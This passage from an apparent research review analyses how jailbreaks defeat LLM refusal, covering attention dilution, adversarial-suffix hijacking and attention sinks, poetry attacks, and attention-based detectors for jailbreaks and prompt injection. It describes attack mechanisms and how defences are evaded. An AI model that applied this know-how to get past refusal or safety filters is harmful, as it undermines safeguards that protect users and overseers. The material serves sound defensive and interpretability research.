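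On Llama-3.1-8B, another defence, Token Highlighter, did better than sharpening on both measures, reducing attack success to 28% with a win rate of 84.6%. SmoothLLM reduced attack success to 9%, but the win rate fell to 67.1%. Sharpening has the practical advantage of needing no gradients or extra passes through the model.

Hu and colleagues also let the attacker adapt by running the suffix search against the sharpened models. Averaged over the four models, the search succeeded on 42% of requests without sharpening, 34% at T = 0.4 and 23% at T = 0.2. Much of the change came from Qwen2.5-7B, where the success rate fell from 63% to 11% at T = 0.2. On Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 11% to 9%, so this test provides almost no evidence about Llama.

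Even a large drop in attack success would not confirm the attention-slipping explanation, because Hu and colleagues suggest two ways sharpening might work. Attention may return to the harmful request, so that the model detects it and refuses. Or attention may concentrate on the jailbreak text, so that the model's answer no longer addresses the request and is useless to the attacker. In the second case, attack success would fall even though attention had moved further from the request.

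The reported results don't show which of these happened. The grader labels each answer only as safe or unsafe, so a refusal and a confused answer both count as safe. Sorting the safe answers into refusals and irrelevant replies would have helped, and so would measuring the attention rate again with sharpening on.

### Complying and refusing runs

If a loss of attention to the request causes compliance, attention should differ between jailbreak prompts that a model answers and those it refuses. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They began with much the same hypothesis, which they call wrapper leakage, that jailbreak text (the "wrapper") draws attention away from the request and so biases the model towards complying.

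They combined 200 AdvBench requests with four hand-written jailbreak templates and two harmless ones, and ran them on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they kept only the requests it refused without a template, which left 130 for Llama, 198 for Qwen and 32 for Mistral. A language model then classified each answer as complying, refusing or incoherent.

The harmful templates shifted attention from the request to the added text, but to the same extent whether the model complied or refused. Gautam and colleagues also compared how widely attention spreads and how much of it goes to the start token, and neither measure reliably distinguished compliance from refusal in any layer or model.

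This is the most direct evidence against attention slipping as an explanation of compliance, but it isn't a strict replication. Hu and colleagues measure attention from the last prompt position, while Gautam and colleagues measure it from the request's tokens. A token in the request can attend to a template without affecting what the last position takes from the request. Hand-written templates may also work differently from optimised suffixes. The comparison also summarises attention by layer, so it could miss a difference confined to a few heads, such as the eight that Arditi and colleagues studied.

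In another experiment, Gautam and colleagues ran a single jailbreak prompt 100 times on each model, with some randomness in the choice of words. Llama-3.1-8B complied in some runs and refused in others. Its attention within the prompt must have been the same each time, because the model computes those weights before it picks the first word of the answer. The attention rate therefore can't explain why the model refused in one run and not in another, though it could still affect how often the model refuses.

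On Llama, a simple classifier could predict the outcome from the running state or the MLP values at several early positions in the answer. This is not very surprising, since a refusal often becomes obvious within a few words.

### Restoring attention to the request

The missing experiment would start from a successful jailbreak prompt, raise attention to the harmful request alone, and check whether the model refuses again. A researcher could do this by adding a constant c to the attention scores of the request's tokens before the softmax. To raise the request's total weight from p to q, the constant has to be

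c = ln( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) )

In the earlier example, the suffix reduced the request's weight from 0.20 to 0.06. Restoring it to 0.20 takes c = ln(0.188 / 0.048) ≈ 1.4. If the suffix held 0.70 of the weight before this change, it would still hold about 0.60 after it, so most of its influence would remain. If the model then refused again, that would be good evidence that the lost attention mattered.

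The usual controls are to apply the same increase in weight to other tokens and to repeat the test on harmless requests. The opposite test would also be informative. If the explanation is right, reducing attention to a plain harmful request to 30% of its usual value, with no jailbreak text, should produce more harmful answers.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that jailbreaks fail when the final template tokens can't attend to the suffix. This is a poor test of whether the suffix works by drawing attention away from the request, because blocking the suffix both removes its content and returns its attention weight to the rest of the prompt, including the request.

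Gautam and colleagues added a bias to the attention scores of selected heads in chat models and found weak and inconsistent effects on compliance. However, they had selected these heads because removing them reduced compliance. Different heads might carry the harmful request to the end of the prompt.

They also trained models to keep their attention steady, by penalising any difference between a head's attention weights on a plain prompt and its weights on the same prompt with added text. If shifting attention is a main cause of jailbreaks, this should make models safer. On ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, attack success fell from 49% to 24% in Gemma-3-27B, but only from 35% to 31% in Llama-3.1-8B. With 100 prompts, Llama's four-point drop could easily be chance. In Qwen3-4B, attack success rose from 6% to 27%. The training also changed the heads' value and output matrices, so the improvement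 in Gemma might not come from attention weights alone.

The best evidence that restoring attention can help comes from a different kind of language model, the guardrail, which classifies a text as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid a harmful passage in harmless text from Wikipedia. As the total length increased from about 250 to 32,000 words, the share of harmful texts that the guardrails detected fell on average from 76% to 25%.

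To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, they then filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage. Detection fell much less, from 85% to 68%. In six guardrails they examined more closely, attention to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier value when the filler was harmless, but rose slightly when the filler was more copies of the passage. So harmless text can make these classifiers miss harmful content by diluting it, even without adversarial wording.

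Chen and colleagues then selected the 5% of heads that most consistently gave more attention to the harmful passage than to the filler, and multiplied their attention from the deciding position to the passage by 2, 4 or 8. Detection rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points respectively. The same change in an equal number of random heads lowered detection by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

The comparison with random heads makes this a convincing test for guardrails, but the effect is small. These six models detected 47.8% of harmful texts before the change, and 70.2% when given only the harmful passage. Increasing attention in the selected heads therefore raised detection by less than a third as much as removing the filler did.

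It is also unclear how far the result applies to jailbreaks. A guardrail only has to detect harmful content, and Wikipedia text doesn't push it towards either answer. Jailbreak text may do more than compete for attention. According to Yin and colleagues, the added text itself causes the loss of refusal by suppressing certain heads, while the request's own contribution stays similar across types of heads. If they are right, a chat model could attend to the harmful request as much as before and still answer it.

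## Does an adversarial suffix take over the end of the prompt?

In Gemma-2-2B, an adversarial suffix largely does take over the end of the prompt. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes supply an unusually large part of what attention adds to the final template tokens, and that blocking those tokens from attending to the suffix makes nearly every successful attack fail. The evidence for Llama is much weaker, and consists of a defence based on this finding that also worked on Llama-3.1-8B.

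### Suffixes that work on many requests

An automatic search usually produces a suffix for a particular harmful request, but some suffixes also work on requests not used in the search. Ben-Tov and colleagues call these suffixes more universal and investigated why they work on more requests. They collected about 1,200 suffixes for Gemma-2-2B and 741 harmful instructions, giving almost 890,000 possible combinations, and graded the model's answers with the StrongREJECT classifier.

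A suffix that works on 600 of the 741 instructions has a universality of 0.81, and one that works on 30 has a universality of 0.04. Both come from the same kind of search and look similar, so comparing them is more informative than comparing a suffix with ordinary prose.

The 1,200 suffixes all come from one search method on one small model, Gemma-2-2B. Testing so many makes the pattern in that model more certain, but it can't show whether other models work the same way.

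### Blocking the path from the suffix

The knockout experiment starts from attacks that succeed. For each attack, it involves four steps:

1. Mark which positions hold the harmful request, the suffix and the final template tokens.
2. At the final template tokens, set the attention scores for all suffix positions to minus infinity.
3. Let the model write its answer.
4. Grade the answer and compare it with the one from the unaltered run.

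Nearly every successful attack failed after this change. Blocking other paths through the prompt did much less damage.

Part of this result follows from the order of the prompt. The request comes before the suffix, and the causal mask stops earlier positions from attending to later ones, so nothing at the request's positions depends on the suffix. If the block covers every layer, no information from the suffix can reach the final template tokens. The model then generates the first word of its answer almost as if the suffix were missing, except that the request is further away than in a plain prompt. Since the model refuses the plain request, it should open with a refusal here too.

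The weights of a single head lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the last position gives 0.70 of its attention to the suffix, 0.06 to the request and 0.24 to everything else. Blocking attention to the suffix raises the request's share to 0.20 and the share of everything else to 0.80. If the suffix had only diluted attention, the head would have had these same weights without it.

The request has more routes to the answer. Suffix tokens can attend to it and pass its content on, and the answer's own tokens can attend to it directly. This may be why blocking a single path from the request has less effect. A small effect doesn't mean the model ignores the request, because in a successful attack the answer is about the requested topic.

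### Is the suffix only needed for the opening words?

Each new answer token in the blocked model can still attend directly to the suffix. The attack might therefore fail only because the model has already begun to refuse, and models tend to finish a refusal once they start one.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by controlling how the answer begins. In some runs they forced the opening words, and in one control they supplied an agreeing start for the model to continue. When they blocked the path from the suffix to the final template tokens, most suffixes still failed more than 60% of the time.

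This result is the most informative part of the knockout experiment because the order of the prompt doesn't guarantee it. The model had already agreed and could still attend to the suffix from every answer token, but it usually didn't give a harmful answer. The information that the final template tokens get from the suffix must therefore affect more than the first few words of the answer. Later answer tokens also attend to the template positions, so that information can keep affecting the answer.

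With a failure rate above 60%, the success rate could still be up to 40%. Some attacks recovered when the model started by agreeing, so part of a suffix's effect probably comes from that opening.

### Copying attention outputs from a successful attack

Knockout shows that an attack needs the path from the suffix. To test whether the information on that path is also sufficient, Ben-Tov and colleagues used activation patching on 300 matched pairs of one successful and one failed attack. They copied attention outputs at the final template tokens from the successful run into the failed run, and found that this could make the failed attack succeed.

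This result is less surprising the more a patch replaces. If a researcher copied the attention outputs from the successful run at all of the final template tokens in every layer, the running states at those tokens would match that run exactly, and so would the probabilities for the first word of the answer. Patching only a few layers is a harder test.

Even a complete patch doesn't determine the rest of the answer, because from the second word onwards the model can attend to the failed suffix as well as to the altered template positions. If the model still gives a harmful answer, the failed suffix was not actively preventing one, and what had been missing was in the attention outputs at the end of the prompt.

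Patching copies the outputs and not the weights alone, so the experiment doesn't show that the attention weights made the difference. The successful suffix might receive more weight, or it might receive the same weight and pass on different content.

The following example uses an invented attention head to show how the two could be separated. The last column gives the head's contribution along the refusal direction, so a higher number favours refusal. The content along that direction is −1 for the failed suffix, −2 for the successful suffix, and 2 for the rest of the prompt in both cases.

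| Weights taken from | Content taken from | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attack | Failed attack | 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 | 0.5 |
| Successful attack | Failed attack | 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 | −0.1 |
| Failed attack | Successful attack | 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 2 | 0 |
| Successful attack | Successful attack | 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 2 | −0.8 |

Copying whole outputs compares only the first row with the last. To fill in the middle rows, a researcher would copy only the weights in one run and only the content in another, leaving the other part unchanged each time. Both the weights and the content matter in this example, but a heatmap would show only the change in weights from 0.5 to 0.7.

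### The dominance score

Ben-Tov and colleagues use a dominance score to measure how far the suffix takes over. The score compares what one part of the prompt contributes to the attention output at the final template tokens with the whole output. Like norm-based attention, it includes the content from each position as well as the attention weight, but it also accounts for direction.

Let y be the attention output of one layer at one template position, and let y(S) be the part of it that comes from the tokens of a span S, added up over all heads. Scaled so that the scores of all spans sum to 1, the dominance of S can be written as

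D(S) = (y(S) · y) / ‖y‖²

The dot product is large when the span's contribution is long and points the same way as the whole output. Suppose there is one head and only two sources:

| | Weight | Content | Contribution | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.8 | (1.25, −1.25) | (1, −1) | 0.25 |
| Suffix | 0.2 | (15, 5) | (3, 1) | 0.75 |

The output is (1, −1) + (3, 1) = (4, 0), and its squared length is 16. The suffix's dot product with the output is 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 12, so its share is 12 / 16 = 0.75. A heatmap of attention weights would highlight the request, even though the suffix supplies three quarters of the output.

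The score can be negative or greater than 1. If the suffix contributed (3, 0) and the request (−1, 0), the output would be (2, 0), so the suffix would score 1.5 and the request −0.5. The request's contribution would point in the opposite direction from the output, and the suffix's larger contribution would outweigh it.

In Gemma-2-2B, adversarial suffixes had over 1.5 times the dominance of other added texts. The comparison is needed because any text placed just before the final template tokens is likely to receive some attention from them. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe the suffixes' dominance as irregular and aggressive "hijacking". The word refers to the size of the contribution, and the score alone doesn't show how that contribution affects the answer.

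The request's own contribution to the final template tokens fades from the early layers onwards, which fits the fall in the attention rate that Hu and colleagues measured. Information about the request can still reach those tokens through the suffix. The suffix comes after the request, so by the middle layers the running states at the suffix positions can contain information about what the request asked for. The dominance score counts that information as part of the suffix's contribution, so the request score could be close to zero if almost all the information about the request reaches the template tokens this way.

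### Stronger suffixes dominate more

Suffixes with higher dominance also tend to work on more requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues found this correlation in Gemma-2-2B and again in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

High dominance could be a by-product of a successful jailbreak rather than a cause of it. A model that is about to comply may have a different internal state from one that is about to refuse, and that difference could include higher dominance. More universal suffixes lead to compliance more often, so they would then have higher average dominance even if dominance had no influence on the outcome.

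The correlation also holds among failed attempts. Suppose one suffix works on 80% of requests and another on 5%. According to the study, the more universal suffix tends to have a higher dominance score even on requests where both fail. If dominance only accompanied success, the two should score about the same on those requests. Dominance therefore seems to be a property of the suffix, whether or not a particular attack succeeds.

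High dominance isn't enough for an attack to succeed, since some highly dominant suffixes fail on some requests. Differences between requests could explain this. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) studied when suffixes transfer, that is, work on prompts they weren't made for. Transfer was related to three quantities: how strongly the prompt activates the refusal direction, how far the suffix pushes the model away from that direction, and how far it shifts the model in directions at right angles to it. Similarity in meaning between the prompts was only weakly related to transfer.

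These quantities add information that dominance doesn't capture. Two suffixes could each account for 80% of the attention output at the final template tokens, and so have the same dominance. But if one pushed against the refusal direction and the other at right angles to it, only the first would directly weaken refusal. A push that overcomes refusal for one request might also fail for another that activates refusal more strongly. The third quantity matters because movement along the refusal direction may not be the whole explanation.

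An appendix to the suffix study compares dominance with plain attention weights. This comparison is useful in practice because weights are much easier to collect. Adding up the weight on a suffix requires only the attention rows of the final template tokens, whereas dominance also requires the values and the output matrix of every head. The two measures can differ widely in one head, as the two-source example shows. Across a large set of suffixes of the same kind, the content vectors may vary less, and the weights could then rank suffixes reasonably well even if they don't accurately measure the size of each contribution.

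### Suffix tokens as attention sinks

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a follow-up presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives a more specific account of how a suffix could gain its influence. Its main finding is that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. Weakening these sinks' influence reduced attack success by up to 84%, with smaller effects in other settings. As a relative reduction, 84% would take a success rate of 50% down to 8%.

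The suffix sinks affect the model's running state, whereas the sink at the start of a prompt adds almost nothing to it. The study reports that the suffix sinks shift the state along the refusal direction, and that these shifts accumulate over the layers and make the model less likely to refuse.

This is a reason to be careful with the usual practice of removing sinks from heatmaps. Removing the first token's column makes differences among the remaining tokens easier to see, but removing every column that is bright for many later tokens could also remove the suffix tokens that matter. Checking which columns stay bright across unrelated prompts helps, because a sink in the suffix disappears when the suffix is absent.

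The follow-up also strengthens the causal argument. Knockout removes all of the suffix's influence on the chosen positions at once, which nearly restores the plain prompt. Weakening particular sinks leaves the rest of the suffix in place, so a drop in attack success is better evidence of which tokens are responsible. Both studies find that strengthening the effect makes attacks more successful. The follow-up reports that its results hold across several models and kinds of suffix attack.

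### A defence that weakens the effect

If an attack depends on its suffix dominating the final template tokens, weakening that dominance should make the model refuse again. Ben-Tov and colleagues built a defence on this idea and tested it on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. The defence at least halved attack success, with little loss of usefulness.

In the knockout experiment, the researcher knows where the suffix begins, but a deployed model receives a single piece of user text with no suffix marked. Stopping the final template tokens from attending to any of that text would remove the suffix's influence, along with much of what the model needs to answer an ordinary question. A practical defence has to suppress only the abnormally strong contributions.

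The models did nearly as well on ordinary tasks with the defence as without it, so general damage to the models probably doesn't explain the drop in attack success.

Halving is a weaker effect than the near-total failure under knockout. Some of the gap is expected because a defence that has to spare ordinary text can't remove everything a suffix contributes. But the remaining successes could depend on other routes, such as direct attention from the answer to the suffix. The size of the drop doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

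It also can't be compared directly with the results for attention sharpening, because Hu and colleagues used different attacks. But the two defences suggest different views of the problem, since sharpening strengthens the largest weights while the defence against hijacking weakens the strongest contributions.

### What carries over to Llama

Ben-Tov and colleagues published the study in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, a peer-reviewed journal. Its main results don't all rest on the same models:

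| Result | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the suffix makes nearly all attacks fail | Yes | – | – |
| Copied attention outputs can make failed attacks succeed | Yes | – | – |
| Suffixes have over 1.5 times the dominance of other texts | Yes | – | – |
| More universal suffixes have higher dominance | Yes | Yes | – |
| Weakening the effect at least halves attack success | Yes | Yes | Yes |

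The defence is an intervention, so its success on Llama-3.1-8B is better evidence than a correlation would be. Suffixes probably influence this model partly through unusually strong contributions to the end of the prompt. The result doesn't establish how much of their influence works this way, or whether dominance separates strong suffixes from weak ones in this model.

Part of the knockout result should hold for any model with the same prompt order, because the causal mask alone ensures that a fully blocked suffix can't affect the first word of the answer. The control with an agreeing start is the experiment most worth repeating on Llama, because its result depends on how the model uses the template positions later in the answer, which could easily vary between models. A repeat would need many successful attacks to block, and these were rare when Hu and colleagues ran their suffix search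 on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Jailbreaks in ordinary prose

This evidence does not yet establish that readable jailbreaks work in the same way. The comparison with other added texts gives some reason to doubt it, since the adversarial suffixes stood out from the rest.

The position of the text also matters, because a role-play scenario often comes before the request, where the request's tokens can attend to it. If a researcher stopped only the final template tokens from attending to the scenario, its influence could still reach them through the request. An attack that survived this knockout might therefore depend on the scenario as heavily as a suffix attack depends on its suffix. To cut the scenario off completely, the researcher would also have to stop the request from attending to it. A request rewritten as a poem has no separate added text to block.

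Some evidence suggests that different jailbreaks have a similar effect later in the computation. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports that a vector extracted from the model's activations for one class of jailbreaks can make other, quite different classes less effective. Successful jailbreaks also noticeably lowered the model's internal measure of how harmful a prompt was. But these findings are about activations, and different attention patterns could produce similar activations. For example, a suffix might lower the harmfulness measure by dominating the final template tokens, while a story might lower it by changing how the model represents the request.

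## What attention maps predict about poems and attacks

A simple classifier given only a summary of Qwen3-14B's attention weights can tell harmful requests written as poems from the same requests in prose with 98.5% accuracy. Telling harmful answers from safe ones is much harder, with about 66% accuracy when the requests are all poems or all prose. Sorokoletova and colleagues, who trained these classifiers, conclude that parts of the model other than attention largely determine whether an answer is safe. But their summary discards most of the detail in the attention maps, including nearly everything about individual heads, so the result doesn't rule out a larger role for attention.

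### From attention maps to 72 numbers

The study uses 1,197 harmful prompts in prose and 1,200 poetic versions. The model gave harmful answers to 125 of the prose prompts and 563 of the poetic ones. For each prompt, Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded the attention weights while the model generated the first 50 tokens of its answer. The model has 40 layers of 40 heads, so a 100-token prompt produces 50 × 40 × 40 × 100 = 8 million weights on the prompt alone.

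Four steps reduce these weights to 72 numbers:

1. At each prompt position, keep only the largest weight that any of the layer's 40 heads gives it.
2. Divide the 50 answer tokens into an early, a middle and a late phase.
3. Divide the layers into four groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 4, layers 5 and 6, and layers 7 to 39.
4. Sort the prompt's tokens into six kinds: figurative language, the harmful request, technical terms, scene-setting, function words and punctuation.

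Each combination of the three phases, four layer groups and six token kinds gives one number, for a total of 72. For example, the number for punctuation in layers 5 and 6 during the early phase is an average over 17 answer tokens, both layers and every punctuation mark in the prompt.

Sorokoletova and colleagues derived the layer groups from a separate set of 20 pairs of poems and prose prompts. They measured how similar the layers' attention profiles were and merged the most similar layers step by step. Poems and prose gave the same four groups.

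### What the probes predicted

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal values to find out what information those values contain. Sorokoletova and colleagues trained one probe to recognise the form of a prompt and two to predict whether the answer was safe, one for poems and one for prose. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a probe ranks a random pair of examples, one from each class, in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5.

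| Task | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem or prose | 98.5% | 50.1% | 0.997 |
| Safe or harmful answer to a poem | 65.8% | 53.1% | 0.72 |
| Safe or harmful answer to prose | 67.3% | 50.0% | 0.71 |

For the prose prompts, always predicting "safe" would have been right 89.6% of the time, because few of them got harmful answers. The researchers therefore used 122 prompts with harmful answers and 122 with safe ones, and repeated the test with five different selections of safe ones. This makes 50% the right baseline, but leaves only about 49 prompts in each test. Accuracy varied between tests with a standard deviation of almost 9 percentage points.

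The accuracies come from five-fold cross-validation. The researchers split the data into five parts, or folds, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each fold had served as the test. For the poem-or-prose task, they kept the two versions of each request in the same fold. Otherwise, the probe could have been trained on the prose version of a request and tested on the poem. Any similarity due to the shared topic would then have affected its output, and could even have caused it to classify the poem as prose. With the pairs kept together, every request in the test is new to the probe, so it has to rely on features that poems have in common.

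Two kinds of classifier that can detect more complex patterns predicted safety no better than the simple probe, so the 72 numbers are unlikely to contain a strong signal that the probe missed.

### Length and labels

Length may explain much of the near-perfect result in distinguishing poems from prose, because the poems are on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts and have correspondingly lower mean weights per token. In the probe, attention to punctuation was the strongest sign of prose, followed by attention to function words. Shorter prompts would produce this pattern even if the model had no particular response to poetry.

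The spread of the data fits the same explanation. When Sorokoletova and colleagues plotted the 72 numbers in three dimensions, the poems formed a tight cluster and the prose prompts spread over a much larger region. If the longer text reduces all of a poem's averages to about 30% of their size, it reduces the differences between poems by the same factor.

The token labels could also reveal whether a request is a poem. A plain request probably has little or no figurative language, so its averages for figurative tokens would rest on very few words or none. Attention to figurative language early in the answer helped the probe identify poems. To find out how much the attention weights add, a researcher could train a second probe on only the number of tokens of each kind. If it also reached about 98%, the first probe's accuracy would be no evidence that the model processes poems differently.

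### Is safety decided outside attention?

Sorokoletova and colleagues infer from the weak safety probes that the relevant computation is not concentrated in attention and probably involves the MLPs and the running state. This inference would be sound if the 72 numbers used to summarize attention preserved whatever it contributes to refusal, but the summary can lose that contribution in several places.

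Keeping only the largest weight across a layer's heads can hide a change in one of the other heads. Suppose one head gives a word in the harmful request a weight of 0.30 when the model refuses and 0.05 when it complies, while another head in the layer always gives that word 0.40. The maximum is 0.40 in both cases, so it doesn't show the first head's change.

A change that does affect the maximum can still have little effect on the average over layers. The last group contains 33 of the model's 40 layers. If the maximum in one of those layers falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and the others stay the same, the group's average falls by only 0.006. The researchers grouped the layers by overall similarity in attention, which doesn't show whether the layers in a group have the same role in refusal. If refusal depends on a few heads, as several studies of Llama models suggest, this summary is poorly suited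 to detecting them.

The summary also seems to lose a lot of information, given when the measurements were taken. The 72 numbers cover the first 50 tokens of the answer, and by then a refusal is usually well under way. A refusal and a harmful answer contain different words, so one might expect their attention weights to be easy to tell apart. The labels may explain part of the difficulty, because a safe answer isn't always a refusal. The model could also misunderstand a poem and write something harmless about it.

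Even complete attention maps would omit the content that each head passes on. The running state includes every head's output, so it is not an alternative to attention. The MLPs may well determine what the model does with information about the harmful request, but the study included no probe on MLP values, so there is no comparison to support this.

The probe results hint that attention matters. In both poems and prose, attention to the harmful request was the most important predictor of whether the answer was safe, especially early in the answer. The effect was small, but it involved the same part of the prompt that Hu and colleagues studied.

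Sorokoletova and colleagues acknowledge the limits of keeping only the strongest head, and suggest examining heads individually. One could measure how much attention each of the 1,600 heads gives from the last prompt position to the harmful request. One probe could then be trained on those measurements and another on the MLP outputs at the same position. Their inference would gain support if the MLP probe predicted the outcome well and the attention probe still didn't.

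### What separate heads can add

Research on prompt injection shows how much a summary can lose by treating all selected heads alike. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for a user, such as an email. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested an existing detector called Attention Tracker, which computes a focus score for each head:

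focus = attention to the user's instruction / (attention to the instruction + attention to the data)

Attention Tracker selects the heads whose focus falls clearly when an attack is present, and averages their scores. Kawasaki and Lee instead give every head its own weight, which is approximately

w = (average focus under attack − average focus without attack) / (sum of the two variances)

A head counts for more if its focus changes a lot between the two conditions and varies little within each. Its weight is positive if attacks raise its focus and negative if they lower it.

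The comparison used tasks from AgentDojo, a test set in which a model works with tools in settings such as banking. After training on similar tasks, Attention Tracker had an average AUROC of 0.62 over five models, and the version with separate weights had 0.94. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads focused more on the instruction during attacks, and Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all of these heads.

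The test used only 51 samples, so the 0.94 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.84 to 1. It also involved a different kind of attack. Still, it shows that a classifier can perform poorly when the heads are pooled but well when it treats them separately. This is the main reason to doubt the inference from the poetry study.

### Averaged maps of ordinary and jailbreak prompts

Kadali and Papalexakis compared whole attention maps instead of reducing each prompt to a list of numbers. They drew heatmaps for three models trained to follow instructions: GPT-JT-6B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1. For each layer, they averaged the maps over all heads and all ordinary prompts, did the same for jailbreak prompts, and subtracted one average from the other.

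The differences were consistent but appeared only in parts of the maps. Kadali and Papalexakis take this to mean that jailbreaks redirect attention towards particular instruction or control tokens and leave the rest of the pattern largely intact.

However, the method can't identify such tokens because it averages by position, so a bright cell in the difference map marks a pair of positions, not a type of word. The researchers also padded the prompts to a common length, so the map partly compares text with filler wherever one set of prompts is usually longer than the other.

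The jailbreak prompts differ from the ordinary prompts in topic and style, as well as in containing an attack. They mostly use personas, role-play and explicit instructions to ignore safety rules, and none of the attacks is an adversarial suffix. The heatmaps don't separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones, so they can't show which differences, if any, help an attack succeed.

### A detector built on attention outputs

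The detector that Kadali and Papalexakis built uses attention outputs instead of these maps, and separately the outputs of the complete layers. For each layer, they stacked the vectors from all prompts into a three-dimensional array X, indexed by prompt n, token position t and vector entry k. They then approximated the array with 20 patterns:

X(n, t, k) ≈ Σᵣ aₙᵣ bₜᵣ cₖᵣ, with r running from 1 to 20

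bₜᵣ describes how pattern r varies over positions, cₖᵣ how it varies over the entries of the vector, and aₙᵣ how strongly prompt n shows it. The classifier receives the 20 values of aₙᵣ for each prompt. It separated jailbreaks from ordinary prompts well in all eight models tested, often from the early layers onwards.

This breadth raises doubt about what the detector recognises. The eight models include three without instruction training, a Llama model modified to remove its tendency to refuse, and Mamba, which has no attention. A signal that appears in all of them is unlikely to come from a refusal mechanism. It more probably reflects the type of text, which any language model has to process. Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer where the two types separate well doesn't necessarily cause jailbreaks.

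They also tried an intervention on the Llama-3.1-8B model without refusal. Whenever the classifier gave a layer a jailbreak probability above 0.7, they bypassed either that layer's output or only its attention component:

| What they bypassed | Jailbreaks blocked (of 100) | Ordinary prompts answered normally (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| The layer output | 78 | 94 |
| Only the attention component | 61 | 92 |

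Kadali and Papalexakis conclude that layer outputs capture more of the relevant computation than attention alone. This seems to support the poetry study's conclusion, but bypassing a whole layer also removes its attention, and a larger removal should disrupt more answers. They also counted truncated, repetitive and incoherent answers as blocked jailbreaks, so some of the 78 may only reflect a damaged model.

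The ordinary prompts are a weak control for such damage because the method bypasses a layer only if the classifier flags it, so most of these prompts probably ran with few changes. Bypassing the same layers on ordinary prompts, whatever the classifier's score, would show how many blocked jailbreaks are due to general damage.

### Attention to the system prompt

Siska and Sankaran (2025), in *AttentionDefense*, built a detector that uses attention weights. A small language model receives a fixed system prompt, such as an instruction to refuse any request to disregard its rules, followed by the user's text, and generates one token. The detector takes the last-layer attention weights from this token to each token of the system prompt and passes them to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

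Because the system prompt never changes, every user text gives the same number of weights. With a 20-token system prompt and 32 heads, that number is 640. Prompts of different lengths therefore don't need to be aligned.

Longer user text still takes attention away from the system prompt. Siska and Sankaran rescale the weights within each head to a common mean and spread. If they do this separately for each prompt, it cancels any dilution that reduces all the weights in a head by the same factor, but leaves changes that depend on distance or the content of the user's text.

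They trained the detector on 1,400 jailbreaks and 4,500 harmless prompts that GPT-4 had generated. They then tested it on 269 known jailbreaks collected from the internet and 577 new ones that a system of several language models had produced, with 2,000 ordinary search questions as the harmless examples. The table gives F1 scores at a precision above 0.99, meaning that more than 99% of the detector's alarms were correct:

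| Detector | Known jailbreaks | New jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in Phi-2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Attention in Phi-3.5-mini | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI text embeddings | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 without safety training, asked directly | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 with safety training, asked directly | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Text embeddings are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. The classifier based on them did almost as well on known jailbreaks as the one based on Phi-2's attention weights, but much worse on new ones. This is the best evidence in the study that attention weights contain useful information beyond the meaning of the text.

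An F1 of 0.86 at this precision means the detector caught about 76% of the jailbreaks. It raised at most four false alarms on the 2,000 search questions, or 0.2%. In use, attacks are much rarer than in this test. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, only about one alarm in four would be correct at the same false alarm rate.

The comparison also slightly favours the attention detector. Siska and Sankaran tried several system prompts and report results for the one that worked best on the new jailbreaks, while the embedding classifiers had no system prompt to choose. The new jailbreaks also started from categories in the known collection, and nobody adapted them to evade this detector.

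Phi-2 has no safety training, so its attention to the system prompt can't show a trained safety response being overridden. Phi-3.5-mini, which has safety training and refuses more often, made a worse detector. Siska and Sankaran conclude that safety-trained models may be less suitable for this method. The result could also mean that the detector mainly recognises what kind of text follows the system prompt.

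In the paper's own example, the harmless prompt is a nine-word question about an actress's age, while the jailbreak is a friendly message of about a hundred words that praises someone's programming and asks for tips. A classifier could separate these by length or tone without any information about harm.

### Recognising the form of an attack

Most tests of jailbreak detectors compare jailbreaks with plain, harmless prompts. A detector that recognises harm and one that recognises the form of an attack would both do well on such a test. Two other kinds of prompt can tell them apart:

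| Prompt | Flagged by a detector of harm? | Flagged by a detector of form? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in jailbreak text | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless request in plain prose | No | No |
| Harmless request in jailbreak text | No | Yes |
| Harmful request in plain prose | Yes | No |

The most informative addition to the poetry study would be harmless poems that match the harmful ones in length and style. For Siska and Sankaran's detector, it would be harmless messages that match the jailbreaks in length, tone and role-play.

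Wang, Wei and colleagues made this kind of comparison for probes on the running state in *False Sense of Security* (2025). They trained the probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions, with at least 98% accuracy on similar data. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to a question about bread.

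On these harmless requests, accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%, so the probes wrongly flagged most of them. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored between 9% and 25%. The phrasing had evidently misled this probe, because its accuracy rose to 96% and 98% on the two sets that Wang and colleagues rephrased so that the harmless requests no longer had the typical form of the harmful ones.

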